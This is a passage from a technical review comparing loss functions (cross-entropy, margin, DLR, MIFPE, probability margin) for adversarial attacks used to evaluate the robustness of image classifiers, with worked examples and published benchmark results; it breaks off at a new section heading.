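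To estimate how common this is, Liu and colleagues attacked six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD on CE and with three other attacks, then looked at the images on which PGD failed and another attack succeeded. On a ResNet-18, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed. PGD's failed attempts on these images had, on average, a CE 0.105 higher than Carlini and Wagner's successful ones. Across the models and attacks, Liu and colleagues estimated the rate at 1.5% to 3%.

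That range is probably a little too high. It appears to count every image on which PGD failed and the other attack succeeded, but a positive average difference doesn't mean that PGD reached the higher CE on each one. On some images, PGD may have got stuck before reaching a high CE. Even so, one or two percentage points matter on a leaderboard where neighbouring models often differ by less. In response, Liu and colleagues built a staged attack that first lowers the true class's probability and then concentrates the remaining probability on one rival.

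### The same gap without gradients

CE also has gradient problems. For example, its gradient can round to zero when the classifier is very confident. If PGD does better with the margin loss than with CE, the reason could therefore be a better goal or a better gradient. An attack that uses no gradients helps to separate these two explanations.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) describe Square Attack as a random search. At each step, the attack changes the colours in a randomly placed square, computes the loss on the new image, and keeps the change only if the loss has improved. It needs the classifier's scores but not its gradients. Its default loss for untargeted attacks is the margin loss.

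In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) ran Square Attack with both losses on a normally trained ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier with a thousand classes. They allowed up to 15,000 steps and limited the perturbation to an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255.

| Loss | Success rate | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| CE, untargeted | 85.0% | 2,601 |
| CE, locked onto a target early | 98.0% | 1,791 |
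| Margin loss, untargeted | 98.7% | 1,453 |
| Margin loss, locked onto a target early | 98.7% | 1,583 |

The attack uses no gradients, so bad gradient directions can't explain the gap of nearly 14 points. Rounding could still contribute, because a random search can't detect progress while CE rounds to exactly 0. Tariolle and Yger attribute the gap to class drift, in which the attack uses its steps to raise the probability of one wrong class and then another. They argue that this happens because CE rewards any decrease in the true class's probability, whichever class gains it.

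The locked version tests this explanation. It starts as an ordinary untargeted attack on CE, then after a short time switches to targeting only the wrong class that has the highest score at that point. This closes almost all of the gap. Locking does not improve attacks that use the margin loss, which already targets the highest-scoring wrong class at every step. Switching anywhere between step 5 and step 500 gave similar results.

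The choice of target matters. In a shorter test with 10,000 steps, untargeted CE succeeded on 81% of images, while CE aimed at a random wrong class succeeded on only 53%. CE aimed from the start at the original image's runner-up class succeeded on 96%.

These results come from about 100 images, and 98.7% of 100 isn't a whole number, so the rows of the table may not all cover the same images. The effect also depends on the model. On the four other normally trained networks, Square Attack with CE already succeeded on every image within 10,000 steps. On two adversarially trained networks, locking onto a target made no significant difference, because the attack either succeeded within about 100 steps or didn't succeed at all. Drift would probably be smaller with only ten classes, but Tariolle and Yger didn't test that.

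For targeted attacks, by contrast, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the margin loss needed more queries than CE on the target class, especially on ImageNet. They suspect that the strongest rival class kept changing from step to step, so that successive changes to the image cancelled out. The bounds on CE suggest why using it as the objective is less of a problem here. A targeted attack minimises CE for the target class, so the guarantee that low CE gave the defender before now helps the attacker. Once that CE falls below log 2, the target has more than half of the probability, so the attack must have succeeded.

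### A search can miss the right goal

The guarantee for the margin loss applies to its highest value over all allowed changes, but PGD and similar attacks search locally and may stop at a lower peak where the classifier is still right.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, show how this can happen with a single input value and three classes. A numerical version has an input x between −1 and 1 and these logits:

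- true class: 0
- class A: −0.5 + 0.4x
- class B: −0.5 − 0.7x

The margin loss is the larger of the last two, so its graph is a V with its lowest point at x = 0. It rises to −0.1 at the right end, where the classifier is still correct, and to 0.2 at the left end, where the classifier predicts class B. An attack that starts to the right of 0 climbs towards class A and fails. An attack therefore has a 50% chance of success with one random starting point and a 75% chance with two.

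CE does better on this example, although it is a less exact objective. It depends on the logits of both rival classes, and class B's logit changes faster, so the CE gradient points left from every start below x = 0.51. A single random start therefore succeeds about 75% of the time.

Gowal and colleagues also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, PGD on the margin loss with two random starts found one 96.16% of the time. The success rate was 100% when the input could be perturbed into either wrong class and 92.39% when it could be perturbed into only one. Maximizing each logit difference separately, as BETA does, always finds an adversarial example for a linear classifier if one exists, because a linear function has no local maxima below the global one, but this is not guaranteed for deep networks.

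Trained networks show the same trade-off. When Liu and colleagues ran 500 steps of PGD on cross-entropy and 500 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack on a ResNet-34, both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the test images. PGD alone succeeded on another 1.84%, and Carlini and Wagner's attack alone on another 1.57%. On a network with a different defence, MART, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on 53.70% of images and PGD on 48.47% under an ℓ∞ limit, but under an ℓ2 limit the rates were 48.60% and 60.42%. The two attacks differ in more than their loss, so the ℓ2 result is probably due to how Carlini and Wagner's attack searches.

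*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) also concludes that no single loss is best on every model. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss performed about equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some. They start with the margin loss when tuning an attack on a new model.

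## Vanishing gradients and the scale of the logits

Cross-entropy also has a numerical weakness. Its gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident, and when confidence is very high, the computer may round part or all of the gradient to zero. The attack then moves in a poor direction or doesn't move at all, even if the image would be easy to attack. The gradient of the margin loss doesn't shrink this way.

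### The two gradients

By the chain rule, the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels is a sum over the logits. Each term is the gradient of one logit, ∇zᵢ, times the derivative of the loss with respect to that logit. With the derivatives used earlier to check the sign of the loss, the gradient of CE is

∇CE = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ pᵢ·∇zᵢ, summed over all i ≠ y

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the first term can be shared out among them:

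∇CE = Σ pᵢ·(∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over all i ≠ y

For the margin loss, only the true class and its strongest rival, r, contribute:

∇(−m) = ∇z_r − ∇z_y

Each bracketed term is a direction that raises one wrong class's logit relative to the true class's. The margin loss uses the direction for the wrong class with the largest logit, without scaling it. CE averages the directions for all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities, and multiplies the result by 1 − p_y, which approaches 0 as p_y approaches 1.

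For the cat photograph, 1 − p_y is 0.214. Multiplying every logit by 10 would not change the classifier's prediction on any image, but it would reduce 1 − p_y to 0.0000003. Multiplying by 20 would reduce it to about 10⁻¹³. The gradients of the logits would grow by the same factor of 10 or 20, which hardly offsets the decrease.

### What rounding removes

Most attacks run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. This limited precision causes problems when an attack subtracts two numbers that are both close to 1. A tiny gradient isn't a problem in itself, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent numbers as small as 10⁻⁴⁵.

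With two classes and a margin of m, softmax computes the true class's probability as 1 divided by 1 + e^(−m). The next 32-bit floating-point number above 1 is about 1 + 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Once the margin exceeds 16.6, e^(−m) is less than half of that gap, so the sum rounds to 1, the probability becomes exactly 1, and the true class's derivative, p_y − 1, becomes 0. The rival's derivative involves no such subtraction and stays nonzero at much larger margins.

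| Logit margin | Exact size of both derivatives | True class's, in 32 bits | Rival's, in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 15 | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.06 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 17 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 110 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0 | 0 |

At a margin of 15, the true class's derivative is already 17% too large. At 17, the attack uses only the gradient of the rival's logit, which can be worse than leaving the image unchanged. Suppose that on an image with two pixels, the true class's logit has the gradient (−1, 6) and the rival's has (1, 2). The correct direction is the difference, (2, −4), so PGD should raise the first pixel and lower the second. Without the true class's term, it follows (1, 2) and raises both. For each unit that both pixels rise, the rival's logit rises by 3 and the true class's by 5, so the margin grows.

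In the two-pixel classifier from the first PGD example, the rival class's logit is always 0, so its gradient is zero. Without the true class's term, the whole gradient would be zero.

The limits depend on the number format. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the margins at which e^(−m) itself becomes too small to represent. The limits for the true class's term follow from the same calculation as above.

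| Format | True class's term vanishes above a margin of | Rival's term vanishes above a margin of |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 7.6 | 16.6 |
| 32-bit | 16.6 | 103.3 |
| 64-bit | 36.7 | 744.4 |

An attacker can avoid the first limit by computing the true class's derivative as minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities, which requires no subtraction from 1, but the second limit remains.

### What taking the sign hides

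Gradient shrinkage alone does not harm PGD under an ℓ∞ limit, because the attack uses only the sign of each entry, and 10⁻³⁰ has the same sign as 1. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attack divides the gradient by its length. This also cancels the shrinkage, but computing the length requires squaring the entries, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of any entry smaller in magnitude than about 10⁻²³ is 0. Shrinkage fully affects attacks that use the gradient at its natural size or weigh the loss against the size of the change.

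Taking the sign of the gradient does not protect against rounding. Croce and Hein point out that the sign of 0 is 0, so a pixel with a zero gradient does not change. If every entry of the gradient is 0, the image never leaves its starting point. Rounding can also remove one of two opposing terms and leave a gradient with the wrong sign, as in the two-pixel example above.

### Two defences with oversized logits

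Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published as robust in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD on CE with ε = 0.031, first on the original logits and then on the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. Dividing the logits by a positive constant doesn't change any prediction, so the true robust accuracy is the same in all four cases. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the measurement much more accurate.

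On the full test set, the network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. PGD on the unscaled CE left a robust accuracy of 78.94% at each of three very different step sizes, while PGD on the margin loss lowered it to about 40%. Yu and Xu plotted the gap between this network's two largest logits, which ranged up to about 25,000. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 1,000 leaves 10, which 32-bit arithmetic handles well.

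Rescaling the logits isn't always enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One of these defences classifies an image by finding the nearest of several fixed points, one per class, and its logits are minus the distances to those points. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, so the other classes' probabilities were too small for 32-bit numbers to represent. Dividing the logits by a large constant reduced accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped CE and minimised the squared distance to each wrong class's point, which brought accuracy below 0.5%.

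Tramèr and colleagues left readers to test whether the margin loss would do as well. Croce and Hein ran their attack on a version of this defence trained without adversarial examples, and robust accuracy was 85.58% with CE and less than 0.2% with the margin loss. The two teams' CE figures are far apart, so their set-ups must have differed.

The way an ordinary model is coded can also make its gradients unstable. Another of the thirteen defences combined several networks, took the logarithm of their outputs, applied softmax and then took another logarithm to compute CE. Some of these operations cancel mathematically, but in floating-point arithmetic they made the gradients unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the redundant operations and replaced CE with the margin loss. Accuracy at ε = 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%, and to below 5% when they also targeted every wrong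 class from five random starting points. Because they removed the operations and changed the loss together, the result doesn't show how much the margin loss contributed.

### The DLR loss

The margin loss avoids the exponentials, but its value still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein worried that a defender could exploit this with an extreme rescaling. They looked for a loss that changes only when something relevant to the decision changes. Their answer, the Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, divides the margin loss by another gap between logits:

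DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The maximum is over all i ≠ y, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. On the cat photograph, DLR is −1.5 / (4.0 − 1.0) = −0.5. Adding 100 to every logit changes neither gap, so DLR stays the same. Multiplying every logit by 10 gives −15/30, which is still −0.5. The attacker maximises DLR, which lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right and becomes positive when another class's logit exceeds the true class's. After the attack that changed the logits to 3.0, 3.2 and 2.0, DLR is 0.2/1.2, or 0.167.

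The denominator also affects the direction of the attack. On the original cat photograph, the derivatives of DLR are −1/6 for cat, 1/3 for dog and −1/6 for truck, so the attack lowers the truck logit while raising the dog logit. Raising only the truck logit, from 1.0 to 2.4, increases CE, as shown earlier, but lowers DLR from −0.5 to −0.94. Maximising DLR therefore steers the attack towards images on which the top two classes are close together and the third is well behind.

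The denominator of the DLR loss can't use the second-largest logit in place of the third. While the classifier is right, the numerator is minus the gap between the two largest logits, so dividing by that gap would always give −1. The loss would then be constant, like the classification error, and its gradient would be zero. DLR therefore needs at least three classes.

The targeted version has the same problem whenever the target class ranks third, so Croce and Hein changed the denominator again:

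targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

This needs four classes. Unlike the targeted losses described earlier, it has its minus sign built in, so the attacker maximises it.

### Three losses on 43 models

Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 published models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They ran PGD with several fixed step sizes, and APGD, which adjusts its own step size, using 100 steps and five restarts per image. The table gives the average robust accuracy. Its PGD column shows results for the fixed step size that did best on the most models.

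| Loss | PGD with momentum, step size ε/4 | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Under APGD, the margin loss beat CE by an average of 4.5 points, but about three-quarters of that gap comes from three models. Two are the networks with oversized logits described above, and the third is a handwritten-digit classifier whose accuracy fell to 23.83% under CE and 0% under the margin loss. On the other 40 models, the margin loss was ahead by an average of 1.2 points, though it was behind on some. On the network from Mądry's team, for example, accuracy was 44.56% under CE and about a point higher under the margin loss.

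The difference between the margin loss and DLR is even more concentrated in a few models. On one network, the best attack with the margin loss left 56.71% robust accuracy, while the best with DLR left 35.15%. Croce and Hein give this 21-point gap as the margin loss's worst case against DLR. The margin loss never beat DLR by more than 5 points. But without the three models on which DLR gained most under APGD, the margin loss would have had the better average by about 0.4 points.

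DLR's invariance to scale probably doesn't explain its successes. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither the signs of the margin loss's gradient nor which of two images has the higher loss, so, barring extreme values, an ℓ∞ attack on the margin loss is also unaffected by scale. The remaining difference between the two losses is the third logit in DLR's denominator. If an evaluator can use only one loss, DLR is the safer choice because its failures are milder, but the margin loss does about as well on a typical model. On models trained for ℓ2 robustness, Croce and Hein found hardly any difference among the three losses.

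### Rescaling cross-entropy instead

Both the margin loss and DLR ignore most of the logits. Yu and Xu kept all of them and rescaled the logits before applying CE. They called the result MIFPE, for "minimising the impact of floating-point errors":

MIFPE = CE(T·z / Δ, y)

Here Δ is the gap between the two largest logits on the current image, and T is a constant set to 1. The attack recomputes Δ at every step but treats it as a fixed number when taking the gradient. If it differentiated through Δ as well, the gradient would vanish with two classes, because the rescaled margin would always be exactly 1 and the loss would be constant.

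For the cat photograph, Δ is 1.5. The rescaled logits are 2.67, 1.67 and 0.67, and 1 − p_y rises from 0.214 to 0.335. Multiplying the original logits by 1,000 would not change the rescaled ones.

The value of the MIFPE loss is a poor measure of progress. If an attack changes the logits from (4.0, 2.5, 1.0) to (3.2, 3.0, 2.0), the margin falls from 1.5 to 0.2, but the loss also falls, from 0.408 to 0.315, because the smaller margin leads to a larger scale factor. The loss jumps to 1.315 once cat and dog change places. Before that, an attack that keeps the image with the highest loss could discard one with a smaller margin, so tracking the margin is safer.

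Yu and Xu compared the losses on 19 CIFAR-10 models with 100 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 or 0.031. MIFPE gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19. Its robust accuracy was lower than the margin loss's by 1.0 point on average and 2.2 at most, and lower than DLR's by 1.6 points on average and 5.0 at most. On Atzmon's network, where CE fails because the network's logits are too large, MIFPE and the margin loss nearly tied, at 40.06% and 40.07%.

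That tie fits poorly with Yu and Xu's explanation. They attribute MIFPE's gains to smaller rounding errors, but the gains over the margin loss appear on models whose logits cause no underflow. They argue that rounding errors also hurt the attack when the margin is close to 0, but their own test suggests otherwise. They ran ordinary PGD on CE in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic against a network trained with TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, and the measured robust accuracy hardly changed. If rounding errors were weakening the attack, 64-bit arithmetic should have lowered that accuracy.

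A likelier explanation is that rescaling changes how much weight CE gives each rival class. Suppose a ten-class model has small logits, with the strongest rival 0.2 behind the true class and the other eight 0.8 behind. The strongest rival gets 19% of the weight in CE's gradient, and the rest goes to classes that are further away. MIFPE multiplies the gaps by 5, to 1 and 4, which raises the strongest rival's share to 72%. As the image approaches the boundary, Δ shrinks, the share approaches 100%, and MIFPE behaves like the margin loss. Further from the boundary, the other classes still contribute to the gradient.

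Yu and Xu's results fit this account. Apart from Atzmon's network, their largest improvement over CE, from 61.43% to 53.85%, was on a model whose top two logits were never more than about 0.9 apart. On images where CE failed and MIFPE succeeded, the margin under CE fell quickly towards 0 but stayed positive, which is what happens when an attack spreads probability over many classes instead of promoting one.

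### Choosing the scale factor at every step

Yu and Xu found T = 1 by experiment. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derived a replacement factor, t*, that changes at every step, and called the new loss T-MIFPE. In each of four cases, they chose the factor that maximizes the coefficient of the most important part of the gradient, so that a rounding error of a given size has the least effect.

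| Attack | Stage | Choice of t* |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | before the crossing | the t that maximises t·(1 − p), where p is the top class's rescaled probability |
| Untargeted | after the crossing | λΔ divided by the top class's lead over the true class, but at least 1 |
| Targeted | before success | λΔ divided by the top class's lead over the target, but at least 1 |
| Targeted | after success | as in the first row |

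The constant λ is the underflow limit, 103.3 in 32-bit arithmetic. In the second and third cases, the coefficient keeps growing with t, so only underflow limits its growth.

In the first case, t* is usually close to the original choice of 1. With two classes, it solves t = 1 + e^(−t), which gives 1.28, and for the cat photograph it is about 1.15. After the crossing, with the logits at 3.0, 3.2 and 2.0, t* jumps to 103.3. Dog then has almost all the rescaled probability, and the gradient points in the same direction as the margin loss's. The same happens in a targeted attack before it succeeds, if one class's logit is clearly the highest.

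The theory assumes a rounding error of fixed size, but the rounding error of a floating-point number is roughly proportional to the number's size. The assumption is realistic for 1 − p_y when p_y is close to 1, but it exaggerates the effect of rounding for small scale factors, where no probability is close to 1.

Yu and colleagues tested T-MIFPE on 30 models, and it improved on MIFPE by at most about 0.2 points. On the two ImageNet models it was slightly worse, by 0.02 and 0.08 points. MIFPE is simpler and gets nearly all of the benefit. The team ran only untargeted attacks, so two of the four cases remain untested. Their figures for CE, the margin loss and DLR match those of the 2023 paper to two decimals on the models that both papers cover, although the step-size schedule had changed. They probably reused the old numbers, in which case only the comparison with MIFPE was made under the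 same conditions.

### Where cross-entropy still does well

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak et al., 2020) compared four loss functions and found cross-entropy (CE) the fastest. Each was used for 1,000 targeted attacks on an undefended ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50, and speed was measured as the number of steps until the prediction first changed to the target. One test scaled every step to the same total absolute change in pixel values. The other multiplied each loss function's output by the same constant and let the step sizes differ.

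| What the attack follows | Mean steps, equal change per step | Mean steps, equal multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of CE | 55 | 114 |
| Sign of CE's gradient | 116 | 80 |
| Gradient of the target's logit alone | 80 | 134 |
| Gradient of the margin loss | 95 | 126 |

CE did well here because its gradient vanishes at the end of a targeted attack rather than at the start. The attack minimises the target's CE, whose derivative with respect to the target's logit is p_t − 1. At the start the target has almost no probability, so this derivative is close to −1. If the original class has nearly all the probability, the gradient of CE is practically the same as that of the targeted margin loss. It vanishes only when the target's probability approaches 1, after the attack has succeeded. Ozbulak and colleagues found that, at that point, attacks on CE couldn't push the target's logit as high as attacks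 on the logits could, even when they used the sign of the gradient.

The two gradients are nearly equal at the start, so something else must explain the margin loss's slower result. The team weighted the gradients of the two logits to aim for a lead of 20 instead of using the plain margin loss, and this probably slowed it somewhat. The sign of CE's gradient came last in the first test partly because the test fixed the total change. Under that rule, a small step proportional to the gradient always gains at least as much as one that moves every pixel equally, whereas the reverse holds under an ℓ∞ limit.

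The speed ranking therefore applies to targeted attacks on undefended networks, where attacks rarely need many steps. It is weak evidence about untargeted attacks on defended models, which are the usual test of robustness. The figures Yu and colleagues published in 2025 are a better guide to those. CE did better than the margin loss on 12 of the 30 models, but never by more than 1 point. The margin loss did better on the other 18, by up to 2.7 points on 17 of them and by 39 on Atzmon's network. The rescaled versions of CE did better than both on nearly every model.

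Plain CE is the first stage of some combined attacks, and it also has a clear advantage against randomised defences. Under these defences, the same image can get different labels on different runs, so an attack that stops just past the boundary may fail on the next run. Raising CE keeps lowering the true class's probability after the image crosses the boundary. On all nine randomised defences that Croce and Hein tested, APGD did better with CE than with DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

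## Using several target classes or several losses

At each step, an untargeted attack on the margin loss pushes the image toward the wrong class with the largest logit. That class can change between steps, so that one step undoes the last. It may also require a bigger change to the image than another wrong class would. Attackers can get around both problems by targeting several classes in separate runs, but this is slow. They can also use a second loss to choose the attack's initial direction, which adds almost no computation.

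### When the rival changes between steps

Suppose an attack may change one pixel of a cat photograph by up to 8 levels, in steps of 3. If d is the change in levels, the two wrong classes compare with cat like this:

- dog's logit minus cat's: −0.6 + 0.1d
- truck's logit minus cat's: −0.1 − 0.15(d − 2)²

At the start, dog is at −0.6 and truck at −0.7, so the attack targets dog and raises the pixel by 3 levels. Truck is then higher than dog, at −0.25 compared with −0.3, so the attack switches to truck. Truck's logit peaks at d = 2, so the next step lowers the pixel to its starting value. The attack alternates between these two values until it reaches its step limit. Steps of one level also fail, because the attack settles at truck's peak, where the margin is still 0.1. An attack that targets dog throughout moves the pixel to 3, 6 and then 8 levels above its starting value, where dog leads cat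 by 0.2.

Switching between rival classes isn't always harmful, though. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) compared APGD with a conjugate-gradient attack, which adds a multiple of its previous search direction to each new gradient. Both attacks maximised the margin loss. The conjugate-gradient attack switched rivals more often, but it succeeded on more images for 63 of 64 models. On about three-quarters of the models, a single 100-step run of it did at least as well as five 100-step runs of APGD. An attack that never switches may be stuck with a rival it can't reach. However, the conjugate-gradient attack also made larger moves, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from switching. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) calls variation in the rival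 class "output diversity" and aims to increase it.

### When the nearest class in logits is harder to reach

Antoniou and colleagues illustrated the second problem with a linear classifier that has two inputs and three classes. The starting input, (−0.45, −0.8), belongs to class 1. For a linear classifier, the distance from the input to each wrong class is the logit gap for that class divided by the length of the gap's gradient.

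| Wrong class | Logits behind the true class | Length of the gradient | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 0.547 | 0.758 | 0.72 |
| Class 3 | 0.593 | 1.185 | 0.50 |

Class 2 is closer in logits, but class 3 is closer in input space. Antoniou and colleagues use a limit of 0.4, which is too small to reach either class, so this example uses 0.6. Each step is twice the limit, as in their example, so it ends at the edge of the allowed disc.

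PGD on the margin loss moves the input toward class 2 and reaches the edge of the allowed region with a margin of 0.092. Every later step pushes in the same direction, and the projection returns the input to the same point. Cross-entropy does better because its gradient includes both wrong classes, with nearly equal weights of 0.27 and 0.26, and class 3's logit responds more strongly. After one cross-entropy step, class 3 is only 0.012 behind the true class, while class 2 is 0.318 behind. The next step succeeds with either loss, but cross-entropy lowers the margin only to −0.029, while the margin loss lowers it to −0.104, close to the lowest possible value of −0.119.

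### One run per target class

The thorough remedy is to attack each likely wrong class separately, as BETA does. In the three-class example, the run aimed at class 3 would succeed. AutoAttack also targets likely wrong classes separately, using APGD with the targeted DLR loss, whose denominator is the largest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-largest.

Suppose the cat photograph has a fourth class, ship, with a logit of 0. The denominator is 4.0 − 0.5 = 3.5, so the loss is −1.5/3.5 = −0.43 for dog and −3.0/3.5 = −0.86 for truck. The numerator contains only the true class and the target, so the attack can't switch to a different target, even if the classes in the denominator change rank.

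AutoAttack uses nine targets, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only the highest-scoring wrong classes on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity timed the attacks on eight networks and found that the targeted runs took five to eight times as long as one untargeted run.

The ratio is probably below nine because the attack drops each image once a target has worked. One of the CIFAR-100 networks classifies about 75 images in 100 correctly, and about 43 of those survive a strong attack. The attack would then make 75 runs for the first target and about 43 for each of the other eight. That is about 419 runs, or 5.6 times as many as one untargeted attack, close to the measured ratio of 5.7. Targeted attacks therefore take the most compute on the most robust models.

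Targeted runs seem to take relatively less extra time when the untargeted attack uses random restarts. Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attack five restarts on four other networks. The targeted runs took less than twice as long and lowered robust accuracy by 0.35 to 1.33 points more than untargeted DLR did.

### Starting with CE and finishing with DLR

Al-Najjar and Jelasity wanted to get most of this benefit from a single untargeted attack. APGD computes one gradient before its main loop, averaging over several passes if the model is randomised. Their variant A takes this first gradient from CE and all later ones from untargeted DLR, and variant B does the reverse.

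One gradient can matter this much because APGD's first step has size 2ε. Under an ℓ∞ limit, a step that large moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range, so the first gradient determines which corner of the allowed set the attack starts from.

Variant A+ adds a few steps between the CE gradient and the DLR steps. Each one targets the tenth-ranked class, t, and maximises the targeted DLR loss with its sign reversed. The numerator is then the true class's lead over t, but the denominator makes the loss increase when the true class's logit falls. Suppose the true class has a logit of 4.0, the third- and fourth-ranked classes have 1.5 and 0.5, and the tenth has −1.0. The derivatives of this loss with respect to the logits are −0.22 for the true class, 0.28 for each of the third and fourth, and −0.33 for the tenth. The extra steps therefore lower the true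 class and help the classes behind the strongest rival catch up. The attack changes to ordinary DLR once the tenth-ranked class stops changing on many images at once.

The table gives Al-Najjar and Jelasity's results for a WideResNet-70-16, a large network, trained for robustness on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD on CE | 48.12% | 1,106 |
| Variant B (DLR, then CE) | 47.19% | 1,107 |
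| APGD on DLR | 43.92% | 1,103 |
| Variant A (CE, then DLR) | 43.14% | 1,103 |
| Variant A+ | 42.88% | 1,107 |
| APGD on targeted DLR | 42.70% | 6,343 |

Variant A+ came within 0.2 points of the targeted runs on eleven of the twelve networks tested. On the other, which was trained on photographs of house numbers, the gap was 0.7 points. Variant B was weaker than DLR alone in every test, which is unsurprising because Variant B uses CE at every step except the first.

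Implementations of these variants should reset APGD's record of the best loss when the loss function changes. CE is always positive, while DLR is never positive as long as the input is correctly classified, so if the old CE value were kept, no DLR step before misclassification would count as an improvement.

Four years earlier, Antoniou and colleagues had switched losses halfway through an ordinary PGD run. On all 25 models, 50 steps on CE followed by 50 on the margin loss beat 100 steps on either loss alone. On the 15 CIFAR-10 models, the average improvement over the better single loss was 1.05 points.

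Most of that gain comes from trying both losses. When they ran fifty steps of each loss separately and kept any success, robust accuracy was on average only 0.28 points higher than with the combined run. This also explains why order mattered less for them than for variant B. Starting with CE worked best, but even DLR followed by CE beat DLR alone on every CIFAR-10 model, because the attack had fifty steps to succeed with each loss. Switching from the margin loss to DLR barely helped, presumably because the two losses are similar.

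### The probability margin

A single loss can also make the change from CE to the margin loss gradually. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, subtract probabilities instead of logits:

probability margin loss = p_r − p_y

As before, r is the strongest rival. The loss crosses 0 exactly when the margin loss does, but its gradient is different:

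∇(p_r − p_y) = p_y·∇(−log p_y) + p_r·∇(log p_r)

The first term is the gradient of CE, and the second raises the probability of the rival. On the cat photograph, the weights are 0.786 and 0.175, so CE dominates. At the boundary, the two weights are equal and the sum points in the same direction as the gradient of the margin loss. On the original photograph, the third class, truck, gets 18% of the upward push on the wrong classes under CE, 8% under the probability margin and none under the margin loss. Its share under the probability margin falls to zero as the image approaches the boundary, matching the margin loss.

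Xie and colleagues tested the loss on 29 leading models from RobustBench. With both PGD and APGD, it left lower robust accuracy than CE, DLR or the margin loss on every model. The improvement over the best of the other three was usually 0.1 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and averaged about 1.2 points on ImageNet. The loss may help more on ImageNet because its thousand classes give an attack more incorrect classes to choose from.

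The full method, the probability margin attack (PMA), uses only one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then uses their difference. With a single run, as in the paper's main tests, the first 25 steps minimise p_y. The gradient of −p_y is the gradient of CE multiplied by p_y, so an ℓ∞ attack takes the same steps with either loss, and PMA in effect also begins with CE.

On the 29 models, PMA's robust accuracy was at most 0.37 points higher than AutoAttack's, and PMA took about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. On 27 of the models, PMA's robust accuracy was only 0.05 to 0.2 points lower than that of the 2022 method, which alternates losses. An evaluator who already has PGD with CE and the margin loss can get most of PMA's benefit by switching from one loss to the other.

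The speed allowed Xie and colleagues to attack a million images from a collection of captioned web pictures, after removing broken images, icons and outliers. The pictures have no ImageNet labels, so the team counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's original prediction. For the five best ImageNet models, the attack left more than 59% of predictions unchanged on the usual test images, but less than 19% on the web pictures. This gap probably overstates the difference in robustness, because many of the web pictures show things outside ImageNet's thousand classes, and a prediction that is little more than a guess is easy to change.

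PMA changed more predictions than PGD with cross-entropy loss, by 3.6 to 11.9 percentage points. Running AutoAttack on the full set would have taken months, so the team ran it on 10,000 random images, where it beat PMA by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

The probability margin is older than PMA. In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, maximised it together with a second term:

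p_r − p_y + λ·‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

The second term is the squared distance between the probabilities for the changed image and those for the original. It gives more weight to classes whose probabilities have already moved, which tends to keep the attack moving towards the class it has been approaching. The weight λ on this term falls steadily to 0, so the attack ends by using only the probability margin. On ten CIFAR-10 networks, one run came within 0.4 points of a margin attack that tried five targets. Sriramanan and colleagues also found that a margin between probabilities made a stronger attack than a margin between logits, four years before Xie's team reported the same result.

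However, using probabilities brings back the rounding problem. On a model with oversized logits, p_y rounds to 1 and the gradient of the probability margin vanishes, as does that of CE. None of the 29 leaderboard models appears to have oversized logits, so the tests don't reveal this weakness of the loss.

### SDM lowers one class at a time

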